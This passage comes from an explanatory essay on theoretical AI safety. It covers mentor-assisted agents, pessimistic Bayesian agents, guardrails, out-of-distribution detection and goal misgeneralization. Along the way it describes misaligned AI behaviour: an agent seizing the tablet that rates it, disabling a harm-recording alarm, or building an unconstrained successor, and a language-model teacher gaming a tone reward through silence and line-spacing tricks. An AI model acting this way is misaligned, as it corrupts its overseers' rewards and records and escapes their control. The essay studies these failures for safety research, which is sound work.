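In the third reduction, Plaut and colleagues leave the algorithm unchanged and prove that it also earns high reward. They split the agent's regret into two parts. One part comes from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have, as when the robot ruined the dishwasher last week. The other comes from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent actually faces, as when the robot leaves a plate greasy.

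The proof relies on the agent never observing μ, the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent therefore behaves the same way whatever μ is, so the safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every μ that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can then let μ stand for certain probabilities of moving from one state to another, which turns the bound on catastrophe into a bound on how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. The total regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk. In the one-dimensional example, an added risk of 0.032L over a million steps becomes a regret of about 32,000L points.

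This comparison starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and then lets them act separately. That makes it stricter than the guarantee for the Mentee agent, which compares the two from whatever state the agent has reached. Under the stricter comparison, a robot has high regret if it falls into a trap that the housekeeper would have avoided. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that an agent's average regret tends to zero in environments with irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

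However, regret here is measured only against the mentor. If the housekeeper always washes up with plain water, a robot that does the same forever has no regret. Kosoy's agent would eventually use the washing-up liquid, as long as the housekeeper sometimes did. Kosoy can guarantee more because the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true.

### The cost of dimension

The number of questions and the regret both grow, up to constants and logarithms, as

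T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions. The exponent is always below 1, so the share of steps on which the agent asks tends to zero. But with more than a few dimensions it does so extremely slowly. The following table ignores constants.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
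| 5 | 316,000 | 10^24 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^44 |

A robot that acts once a second would need about three years to reach 100 million steps and about 32,000 years to reach a trillion. In one task in Oh and colleagues' tests, the simulated car had 72 sensor readings. If each counted as a dimension, an agent would ask for help about 910,000 times in a million steps.

These figures improve on those from the 2024 paper, where the exponent was (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten.

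The difficulty comes from the need for precedents. To have one within 0.1 of every point on a line from 0 to 1, the robot needs about ten. In ten dimensions, it needs about ten billion. The algorithm avoids needing so many by accepting more distant precedents. For a million steps, its distance limit is about 0.28 in ten dimensions, compared with 0.001 in one. The larger limit can make each mistake much more dangerous, and the regret bound rises to about 534,000L points. If L is 1 and the robot can earn at most a million points, the bound guarantees very little.

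An agent that stays in a small, familiar part of the space will need fewer precedents, but the total number of questions doesn't fall much because the random questions alone account for the numbers in the table. Designers could schedule fewer random questions, but the guarantee would be weaker. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start so that it doesn't have to fill the whole space by asking. They think this could improve the bounds significantly.

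They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it requires so much computation. It needs a collection of candidate policies that approximates the whole class very closely. For a million steps and a class with a VC dimension of 5, their bound on the size of this collection is about 10^38.

### Is the mentor competent?

None of these agents can be much safer than the person they ask. Plaut and colleagues respond that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should make sure it has a mentor who is almost always safe. If there is no such person, it may be better not to use AI for that application. Cohen and colleagues point out that the right mentor depends on the task, so an agent learning to fly needs a pilot and one learning surgery needs a surgeon. With several mentors, an agent may not need to know in advance which is best. *Golden Handcuffs make safer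 AI agents* proves that an idealized Bayesian agent has sublinear regret relative to the best of its mentors.

This is a reasonable answer for work that people already do well, such as surgery and housekeeping. But a mentor who is safe when working alone may not be safe when taking over from a robot. Kosoy's definition requires sanity in every state, including states that no person would have got into. Suppose a robot that can move six pans of hot oil at once delegates to a housekeeper halfway through. The housekeeper hasn't spilled hot oil in twenty years but might now, because they have never held six pans at once.

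Plaut and colleagues' proof also requires the mentor to be consistent, meaning that some policy in the known class predicts every one of the mentor's answers. Under this assumption, the learning algorithm can make very few mistakes. Without it, typical bounds on the number of mistakes grow as the square root of the number of steps, which is too fast for the last reduction to give sublinear regret. A housekeeper who washes the same kind of glass by hand on Monday and in the dishwasher on Tuesday may be perfectly safe, but the theorem doesn't apply unless the robot can observe the reason for the difference.

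### Will the mentor answer in time?

In both theories, the mentor responds within the same step. Real mentors can be slow, especially when many agents need them at once.

Asking for help can go wrong when too many requests arrive at once, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but occasionally ask for confirmation that they are making the safest choice. On the Saturday of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests in a short time that a backlog formed. In some cases, the delayed responses added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. He saw no sign of a software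 failure in the cars and called the episode an "operational management failure".

Plaut and colleagues' theorem limits how many questions one agent asks over a whole run, but not how many agents ask at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 robots each ask once an hour on average, and each answer takes a minute. Twenty operators can normally keep up. If a power cut makes all the robots ask at once, the last one waits 50 minutes for an answer. We should expect such bursts, because similar robots with similar experience will tend to find the same situations unfamiliar.

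Plaut accepts that asking for help may not work if each supervisor has too many agents, but argues that we should not use agents for high-stakes work unless we can supervise them at least partially. Constant supervision would be even harder to provide, and a person might be too slow to check every action. Plaut suggests that an agent should do nothing or follow some other fallback policy until help arrives. This requires a safe fallback, and doing nothing is not always safe. For example, a car that stops in a junction avoids a collision but may block an ambulance. The theorems about mentors do not assume that a safe fallback exists.

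Plaut also studies agents without a mentor, because commercial pressure may lead companies to use agents without enough supervisors. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent has a policy that works well in familiar situations, and at each step it can follow this policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 point but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut prove that for some rewards and some distributions of situations, an agent that always follows the policy on the first step has infinite expected regret.

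They also prove that caution fails if every situation is very unfamiliar. As with the two unlabelled bottles, the agent can't find out whether acting is safe without risking a loss comparable to everything it could earn in the whole run. A mentor could show it with one demonstration. When situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's cautious algorithm has sublinear regret. But its regret bound also depends exponentially on the number of dimensions, so this drawback of relying on similarity remains even without a mentor.

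### Can the robot tell what is similar?

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization by pointing out that people constantly apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones, an ability psychologists and education researchers have studied in detail. In one of their examples, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the two spots would count them as dissimilar despite their similar sizes.

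The agent doesn't need to know this description or the constant L. It only has to measure how far the current situation is from its nearest relevant precedent. Plaut and colleagues consider this easier than building a full description, but admit that their proof requires the distances to be exact. They compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major open problem.

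Local generalization is easy to satisfy in principle, because we can choose any description of the situations. If every two situations are at least 1/L apart, it holds automatically, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. But on a long run, the distance limit falls below 1/L, and the robot treats every new situation as unfamiliar and asks for help. A useful measure of distance has to put many situations close together, but only when the mentor's action in one is also safe in the other.

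The housekeeper lets the glass from the freezer warm up before washing it, but rinses an identical glass from the cupboard under the hot tap straight away. If the robot doesn't measure temperature, the distance between the two glasses is zero, so once it has seen the housekeeper rinse the cupboard glass, it will wrongly rinse the frozen one without asking.

A robot that compares only size, shape and weight can't tell a self-heating mug from the dozens of ordinary mugs it has already washed. It therefore doesn't ask the housekeeper, who would have read the warning on the mug's base. A thermometer would fix this, but engineers wouldn't know which sensor to add.

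## Can pessimism protect against dangers nobody has described?

Suppose the kitchen robot's camera records the warning printed on the base of the self-heating mug. Nobody has told the robot that print on a mug matters. But the robot can consider a world that works like the kitchen it knows, except that wetting a mug with writing on its base leads to disaster. Nothing it has observed rules that world out.

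Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that acts on such possibilities.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each model gives the probabilities of observations and rewards for anything the agent might do. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in each model as it observes the world. It then selects models, from most to least probable, until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It picks the policy whose worst-case performance across these models is best. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic, because it takes more models into account.

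Suppose the robot has three models of what washing would do to an unfamiliar mug, with probabilities of 90, 7 and 3 percent. Washing the mug is worth 0.8 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0 in the third. Leaving it on the counter is worth 0.5 in all three. An agent that averages over the models values washing at about 0.77, so it washes the mug. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also washes it, because the first two models cover 97 percent of its belief and the worse of them gives 0.7. With β = 0.98, the pessimist must include the third model, where washing is worth 0, so it leaves the mug on the counter.

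A pessimistic agent avoids experiments, so it needs a mentor to show it what else is worth doing. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward that mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers whenever every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's, with both measured from the agent's current situation.

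The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns 1 point and tails earns half a point. In the long run, the agent picks heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Why the agent leaves new things to the mentor

In the main safety theorem, an event is anything that a program could recognize from the agent's history up to and including its latest action. "The robot has just put an object with writing on its base into water" is an event. Let E be an event that has never happened. The theorem concerns a twin of the real world, which behaves exactly like the real one until E happens and pays a reward of zero forever afterwards. Let w be the probability that the agent gives to this twin at the start. Then the agent will never be the first to cause E, with probability at least

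1 − (1 − β)/w.

If E ever happens for the first time through an action in the agent's name, the mentor will probably have chosen that action.

The proof relies on the twin and the real world making identical predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can make the agent favour one over the other. A Bayesian agent also rarely loses much confidence in the truth. The chance that its belief in the real world ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent. The twin therefore keeps most of its weight too, and if β is close enough to 1, the agent always has to take it into account. In the twin, causing E is worth nothing, so the agent does something else, or defers if every option is worth nothing. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also used a punishing world that no observation could rule out, but that world trapped the agent in a pointless routine rather than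 protecting others from it.

Designers don't have to know what E is. In a forum post with the same title, Cohen (2020) gives the example "everyone is probably about to be dead". Nobody can define this formally, but the theorem still applies if designers can put an upper limit on how hard it would be to compute.

The list of models must contain the real world, with a twin for every event the designers want to cover. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The twin needs a little extra time to check for E at every step. If the models may use time proportional to t³ over the first t steps, each check may take time proportional to t².

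Delayed harm is more difficult. "The robot has just done something that will probably start a fire tomorrow" is also an event, and it happens as soon as the robot acts. But Cohen notes that recognizing it requires a forecast, so it may fall outside the limits even if recognizing a fire falls within them.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action. This would raise the agent's belief in both the real world and the twin.

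They also make an informal argument about agents that interfere with their own rewards. Suppose the owner rates the robot by typing a number into a tablet. In one model the reward depends on whether the owner is satisfied, and in another it depends on the number, whoever types it. Both models fit everything the robot has seen, so an ordinary reward maximizer might grab the tablet to find out which is right. A pessimist that considers both models leaves the tablet alone, because it expects grabbing it to go badly if the first model is right.

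### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen obtain similar caution using ordinary expected values. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. Once it has earned good rewards for a long time, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying anything new.

Suppose L is 99 and the robot's ordinary work is worth 0.9. A novel plan promises a reward of 1 but has a probability p of leading to −99 forever. The plan is worth

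(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−99) = 1 − 100p,

which is less than 0.9 if p is more than 0.1 percent. If the robot thought that the worst possible reward was 0, it would accept the plan at any risk below 10 percent.

A mentor takes over for one step whenever the agent's best available plan has an expected value of −1 or less. In the example, the novel plan reaches that level when p is 2 percent. As long as the robot has ordinary work to go back to, it ignores such plans. The override matters when the whole situation is unusual, for example because a pipe has burst and flooded the floor.

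Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t this happens with probability 1/t^(1/3), which is 10 percent at step 1,000 and 1 percent at step 1,000,000. The mentor then stays in charge for a period that grows slowly over the agent's lifetime.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret bound of order T^(2/3+ε) for any positive ε. It limits how often, in the first T steps, the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than they would be if its best mentor took over. Ignoring ε and constants, the limit is 10,000 steps in the first million and a million in the first billion. Like Cohen and Hutter's result, the bound measures the agent's prospects from its current position.

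The constants are large, though. With L = 99, one term of the underlying bound is 60,000 × T^(2/3). The bound is informative only if this term is smaller than T, which requires T to be more than about 2 × 10^14. A robot that acts once a second would need nearly 7 million years to reach that value.

### Measuring novelty

Ebtekar and Cohen's proof that the agent is safe requires a precise measure of how new a situation is. They use stopping complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly the present moment. A program that halts when a mug with writing on it first touches water is short, so that moment is novel. A program that halts at the robot's 48,213th plate is longer, because it has to include that number or some other way of picking out that plate, so that moment is less novel.

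For every such program, the agent's prior includes a world in which all rewards become −L as soon as the program halts. Each extra bit in the program's length halves that world's weight. So if a short program halts now, the agent assigns a substantial probability to getting −L from now on, its expected value falls sharply, and a mentor takes over.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize an event E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

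L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a fixed positive constant, the agent never causes E before a mentor has. This guarantee holds with certainty, and unlike Cohen and Hutter's, it doesn't weaken if the real world is complex.

However, the required L is enormous for all but the simplest events. Even if C were zero, L = 99 would cover only events that a six-bit program can recognize. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, would require an L of about 10^30.

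A larger L also weakens the guarantee that the agent will be useful. Over its whole lifetime, the expected number of safety overrides is at most

L × ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

where w is now the prior probability of the real world and γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the real world takes 1,000 bits to describe. With L = 99, the limit is about 7 million overrides. With L = 10^30, it is about 7 × 10^34, which is no limit at all for any robot that could exist. The actual number might be far smaller, but the theorems don't show that one agent can be both well protected and mostly independent within a realistic lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether the trade-off is acceptable.

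The protection fades as an event becomes familiar. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent can't cause it until it has happened 36 times. A robot with that L would have to let the housekeeper wash the first 36 mugs with writing on them.

### Staying close to a person's behaviour

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why a seemingly simpler safeguard, keeping the agent close to what a trusted person would do, can fail. Developers of language models have used a version of this safeguard. They first train a model to imitate human text, then train it to earn rewards while penalizing it for moving too far from the imitator.

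The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and the imitator's probability of taking the same action, averaged over what the agent does. Suppose the housekeeper would never put a phone in the dishwasher. The imitator's training data has no examples of anyone facing that choice, so the imitator assigns a 1 percent probability to putting the phone in. An agent that always puts the phone in has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the housekeeper.

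A careful imitator has to give some probability to many things the person would never do, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out. A reward-seeking agent can pick one of them and do it every time. Cohen and colleagues prove that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to a Bayesian imitator. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, and it does that extraordinarily slowly.

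The researchers tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a teacher and another played a student, and the teacher earned more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 units per conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program rated its silence as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more silent turns into each conversation. It fell silent less reliably when the limit was 10.

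A budget of 10 is enough to make a teacher always do something that the imitator would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. GPT-3.5 compared conversations and rated the original model's teaching above that of the teacher with a budget of 20 in 89 percent of cases. The experiment confirms that an agent can redirect an imitator toward simple behaviour that people don't show. It doesn't test the theory's further claim that strategies for near-maximal reward are generally simple.

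Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns. Suppose one model gives a 70 percent chance that the housekeeper washes a pan by hand and a 30 percent chance that she uses the dishwasher, while another gives 60 and 40. The lowest values are 60 and 30, which add up to 90, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 10 percent of the time. If any plausible model implies that she would never do something, the imitator never does it, and an agent with a limited divergence from the imitator can't do it either. They sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model.

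### A pessimistic guardrail

Pessimism can also be used to check another agent's actions. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. In a vote on whether an action is harmful, the others may outvote that member, but the committee can never underestimate the danger if it always uses the highest estimate of harm that any member gives.

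Bengio and colleagues discard far-fetched theories, keeping a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. They prove that if α is small enough, the true theory will probably never be discarded. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of 1 percent, an α below 0.0005 gives it at least a 95 percent chance of never being discarded.

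The designers don't have to define harm formally, but they do need data about it, which creates a new risk that the agent will tamper with the record. The theories "a fire occurred" and "the alarm recorded a fire" fit the data equally well until the alarm fails, so earlier data can't favour the first. A pessimistic guardrail keeps both theories under consideration. If disabling the alarm counts as harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt to do so.

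Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. With a small α, the pessimistic guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine exploded often. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates of harm. Pessimism had no clear advantage in this test, even though the true theory was always among the 1,024 that the guardrail considered.

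### New is not the same as harmful

Pessimistic agents avoid what is new, including much that is good. The first use of a better detergent is as unprecedented as the first fire, so a pessimistic agent would tend to avoid both. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't achieve anything that is beyond all its mentors. The agent in the coin example beat its mentor only by doing a familiar thing more often.

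In a comment on Cohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that any method that ignores what people value could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Cohen had conceded in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

Pessimism does not stop the robot from repeating familiar harms. If the housekeeper pours cooking fat down the sink every week, the robot will learn to do the same. Fat going down the sink for the 300th time is also an unprecedented event, but it takes longer to describe than the first time did, so the robot gives less weight to the world in which the 300th time leads to disaster. The theorem also does not protect against the self-heating mug if no sensor picks up its warning.

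A Golden Handcuffs agent might also create a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because its prior covers every possible program, including some that never finish. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple lists of models. Cohen suggests approximating it with an adversary that looks for a simple world-model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. This would be safe only if the adversary were good enough to find the relevant model.

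### When the true world is not on the list

All these guarantees assume that the agent initially gives some probability to the real world, or to the real person it imitates. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows how learning can fail without this assumption. Suppose an agent assumes it is watching tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, but the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, doubling each time. After the eight tails, the agent has seen five heads and ten tails, so it gives the next toss a 35 percent chance of heads. The next 16 tosses are all heads. The agent then gives heads a 67 percent chance, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. Its predictions never settle, and it favours the wrong side at the start of each new run.

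A household robot will have the same problem, because its list can't include an exact description of the real world. One reader objected that a well-chosen question can sometimes let an agent identify a process it could never simulate. The reply was that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. The objection is logically correct but offers little reassurance to people who build robots.

Kosoy and Appel proposed a different kind of hypothesis in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the world's behaviour always stays within the set. The agent values each policy by its worst expected result within the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that can use fixed probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects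 it handles, but can describe people only with a set of distributions. The kitchen robot could know how often wet glasses slip without having fixed probabilities for what the cat will do.

Gelb illustrates the difference with a bet. Bob faces two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. An opponent will ask him one of them. Bob can refuse to answer, or he can answer and win $1.10 if he is right or lose $1 if he is wrong. He assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with his answers, so the bet looks good to him. But the opponent can predict Bob's answers and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so he loses about 48 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian player whose hypothesis allows every way of choosing the question sees that any answer could lose money on average, and refuses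 to bet.

Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can learn with such hypotheses. If a robot acts in episodes in a world with finitely many states, its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. They measure regret against the best reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, however the world behaves within the set. Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

This doesn't solve the problem of traps. Suppose the robot can burn out its motor in one episode and earn nothing in any later one. A true hypothesis then has to allow a reward of zero for every action, because every action earns zero once the motor has burned out. The best guaranteed reward is therefore zero, and a robot that burns out its motor in the first episode has no regret. Choosing the set is also difficult. If it excludes mugs that catch fire, the robot isn't prepared for one, but if it allows any object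 to catch fire at any moment regardless of what the robot does, every action looks equally bad.

The first working infra-Bayesian learner dates from May 2026. Aryal and colleagues tested it on a slot machine with two arms that paid out 70 and 30 percent of the time. In risky worlds, the better arm also occasionally took away 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior each lost these points in 4 percent of runs. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of only 1 percent lost them in 65 percent of runs. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's typical regret was 39.6 points, equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

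The program handles only repeated choices with no changing state, and its regret is still linear. Its designers also built in the possibility of risky worlds and specified that the better arm would be the dangerous one. The experiment therefore shows that the agent can cope with a danger that was given the wrong weight, but it doesn't test a danger the designers left out.

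## What should an agent do when it does not recognise a situation?

An agent that is cautious only in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them and then have something safe to do. The theorems about mentors assume that the agent can measure exactly how far a new situation is from old ones, but real detectors are much less reliable. Choosing a safe response is also hard, since even stopping can do harm.

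### What a detector computes

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a leaf given to a program trained on photographs of insects. A detector usually gives each input a score that tends to be high for familiar inputs, and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. The score can be the program's confidence in its own answer. Deep SVDD, a more elaborate method, trains a neural network to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere, and treats an input as less familiar the further it lands from the centre.

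One common measure of a detector is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar cups score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two strange objects score 0.7 and 0.3. The cup scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the detector gets 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector would get 1, and tossing a coin would get 0.5. Someone also has to choose the threshold below which an input is treated as unfamiliar. A threshold of 0.75 catches both strange objects but rejects one of the cups, while a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the cups but misses one strange object.

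Engineers have to build the detector from familiar inputs alone, because nobody has a representative sample of things that nobody expects.

### Why no detector works everywhere

In ordinary classification, a learning algorithm can have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data, as long as the source stays the same after training. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that there is no such guarantee for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They consider a class of detectors and a family of possible worlds, each with its own familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches that of the best detector in the class as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every world in the family.

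Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if the family of possible environments is unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may then look alike. For example, suppose a tenth of the cups in the kitchen robot's training were green, and half of the objects it meets after delivery are unfamiliar. In one house, every unfamiliar object is green. The best rule for that house is to flag everything green, which wrongly flags the familiar green cups, or 5 percent of all objects. In another house, every unfamiliar object is purple, a colour that never appeared in training. The best rule for that house is to flag only purple objects, which makes no mistakes.

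The training data are the same for both houses. If the robot flags green objects, its error rate in the house with purple objects is 5 percentage points above the lowest possible. If it doesn't flag them, its error rate in the house with green objects is 45 points above the lowest possible. Flagging nine in ten green objects at random balances the two risks, but the robot's error rate is still 4.5 points above the lowest possible in both houses, however many cups it trains on.

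Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible to learn even when none of them looks exactly like a familiar one. In that case, detectors built from standard fully connected neural networks can learn if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images. But even if an image has just 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, there are 2^10,000 possible images, so meeting the condition is of little practical help to a robot's builders.

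Some of Fang and colleagues' results are positive. Detection is learnable for images if the unfamiliar ones clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. A kitchen robot could therefore learn to flag a giraffe, but this result doesn't cover a self-heating mug. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work in every setting, so engineers will have to design different detectors for different settings.

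Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount needed can vary by case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker non-uniform definition. This helps explain why detectors often work, but it is less useful for a safety guarantee, because a builder who doesn't know which case applies can't tell when the robot has seen enough data.

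### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player jumps over walls and gaps, avoids enemies and collects a coin. Researchers use it to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the far right. Plaut reports that the agent collects it about 95 percent of the time by the end of training. When researchers move the coin to a random place, the agent ignores it and heads for the right-hand wall, jumping and dodging as skilfully as before.

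Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching the wall equally, so the agent could not learn from its experience which one its designers wanted. More varied training can teach it the difference. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and it then found coins anywhere. However, the designers have to know in advance that the coin's position will change.

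*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the agent could notice the change and ask a supervisor to take over for one time step at a time. Asking for help improved the agent's performance with every method tested. But the methods that relied on the agent's internal state requested help only after the agent had already made its mistake.

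To find out why, the researchers examined the agent's internal state and found evidence that it did not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn full reward by running right, so it didn't need to track the coin. A detector that reads only the agent's internal state can't register that the coin has moved, just as the robot without a thermometer can't detect a frozen glass.

In a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, which Plaut summarizes, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The researchers varied how often each method asked and compared it with a baseline that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. Deep SVDD and an ensemble, both established ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs, did no better than this baseline. Average scores ranged from roughly 8.2 to 9.6, and even the best methods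 had only moderate success.

Two simple rules did beat the baseline. Under the first, the agent asks for help when its most probable action has a probability below some threshold. Under the second, it asks with a small fixed probability at every time step, regardless of the situation.

The second rule works because an agent that is failing tends to spend longer on a level, which gives it more chances to ask for help. Suppose it asks with a probability of 0.2 percent at each step. If it picks up the coin within 50 steps, the chance that it has asked is less than 10 percent. If it is still running against the wall after 1,000 steps, the chance is 86 percent.

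Plaut points out that this rule works only because reaching the wrong goal in CoinRun is harmless, so the agent can stand at the wall until the mentor takes over. If touching the wall killed the agent, it would usually ask for help too late. The rule would help a robot that can't find the mugs, but not one about to sweep a vase off the counter.

Czempin and colleagues suspect that the established detectors failed because a small object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually test, such as photographs of entirely different things. Subtle changes may be more worrying for safety, because the agent remains fully competent while it does the wrong thing.

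### Do detectors do better elsewhere?

CoinRun is a single game, and its coin is unusually easy to overlook. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. In each environment, an agent that had mastered its training tasks faced altered ones. At every step, it could act or let an expert act. Its score was its reward minus a penalty for each step of help, combined over a range of penalties.

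No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Rules based on the probabilities the agent assigned to its actions did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

Choosing a threshold was hard because the agents had no access to the expert or the altered tasks before the test. Danesh and colleagues worked around this by having the trained agent play the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy play the agent, then choosing the threshold that worked best for that pair on the training tasks. Thresholds chosen with full access to the test conditions were only slightly better in most environments. But the method requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the altered tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't imitate the test conditions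 well enough.

They also trained a neural network directly on the test tasks to decide when to ask for help. This isn't practical, because it uses information that an agent lacks in an unfamiliar situation, but it shows how much room for improvement there is. In 10 of the 19 environments, the network's decisions were substantially better than any existing method's, which suggests that comparing a single score with a threshold is too simple a rule. The network also usually did better when it received the raw observations as well as the agent's internal features and action probabilities. An agent trained only to work alone seems to learn few features that indicate when it needs help.

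An alarm can also be correct but unnecessary, because agents often cope with unfamiliar situations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes *FIPER*, a system that raises an alarm only when a robot makes several unfamiliar observations in a row and is also highly uncertain about what to do next. Its designers reason that robots can often handle a brief oddity, but that a long series of them leads to errors that build on each other until the robot can't recover. The system needs only a few successful runs for calibration and no examples of failure. It suits a robot arm that drifts slowly off course, but its warning comes too late if the first wrong movement breaks a vase.

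### Confidence as a warning sign

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each possible letter, which serves as a confidence score. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of questions to see whether these probabilities help predict which answers are right. The probabilities were poorly calibrated in models tuned for chat, so answers with a probability of 90 percent were not right 90 percent of the time. But right answers tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, especially in more capable models.

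A detector can work with confidence scores that are misleading as probabilities if right answers score higher than wrong ones. For example, if a model gave 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones, a threshold of 0.85 would separate them perfectly.

### Commit or abstain

Even an agent that knew exactly how unfamiliar its situation was would have to decide how much unfamiliarity to tolerate. Liaw and Plaut study this problem in a model of an agent with no mentor. The agent either abstains and earns nothing or commits to its trained policy, which can gain at most 1 point but has no limit on what it can lose.

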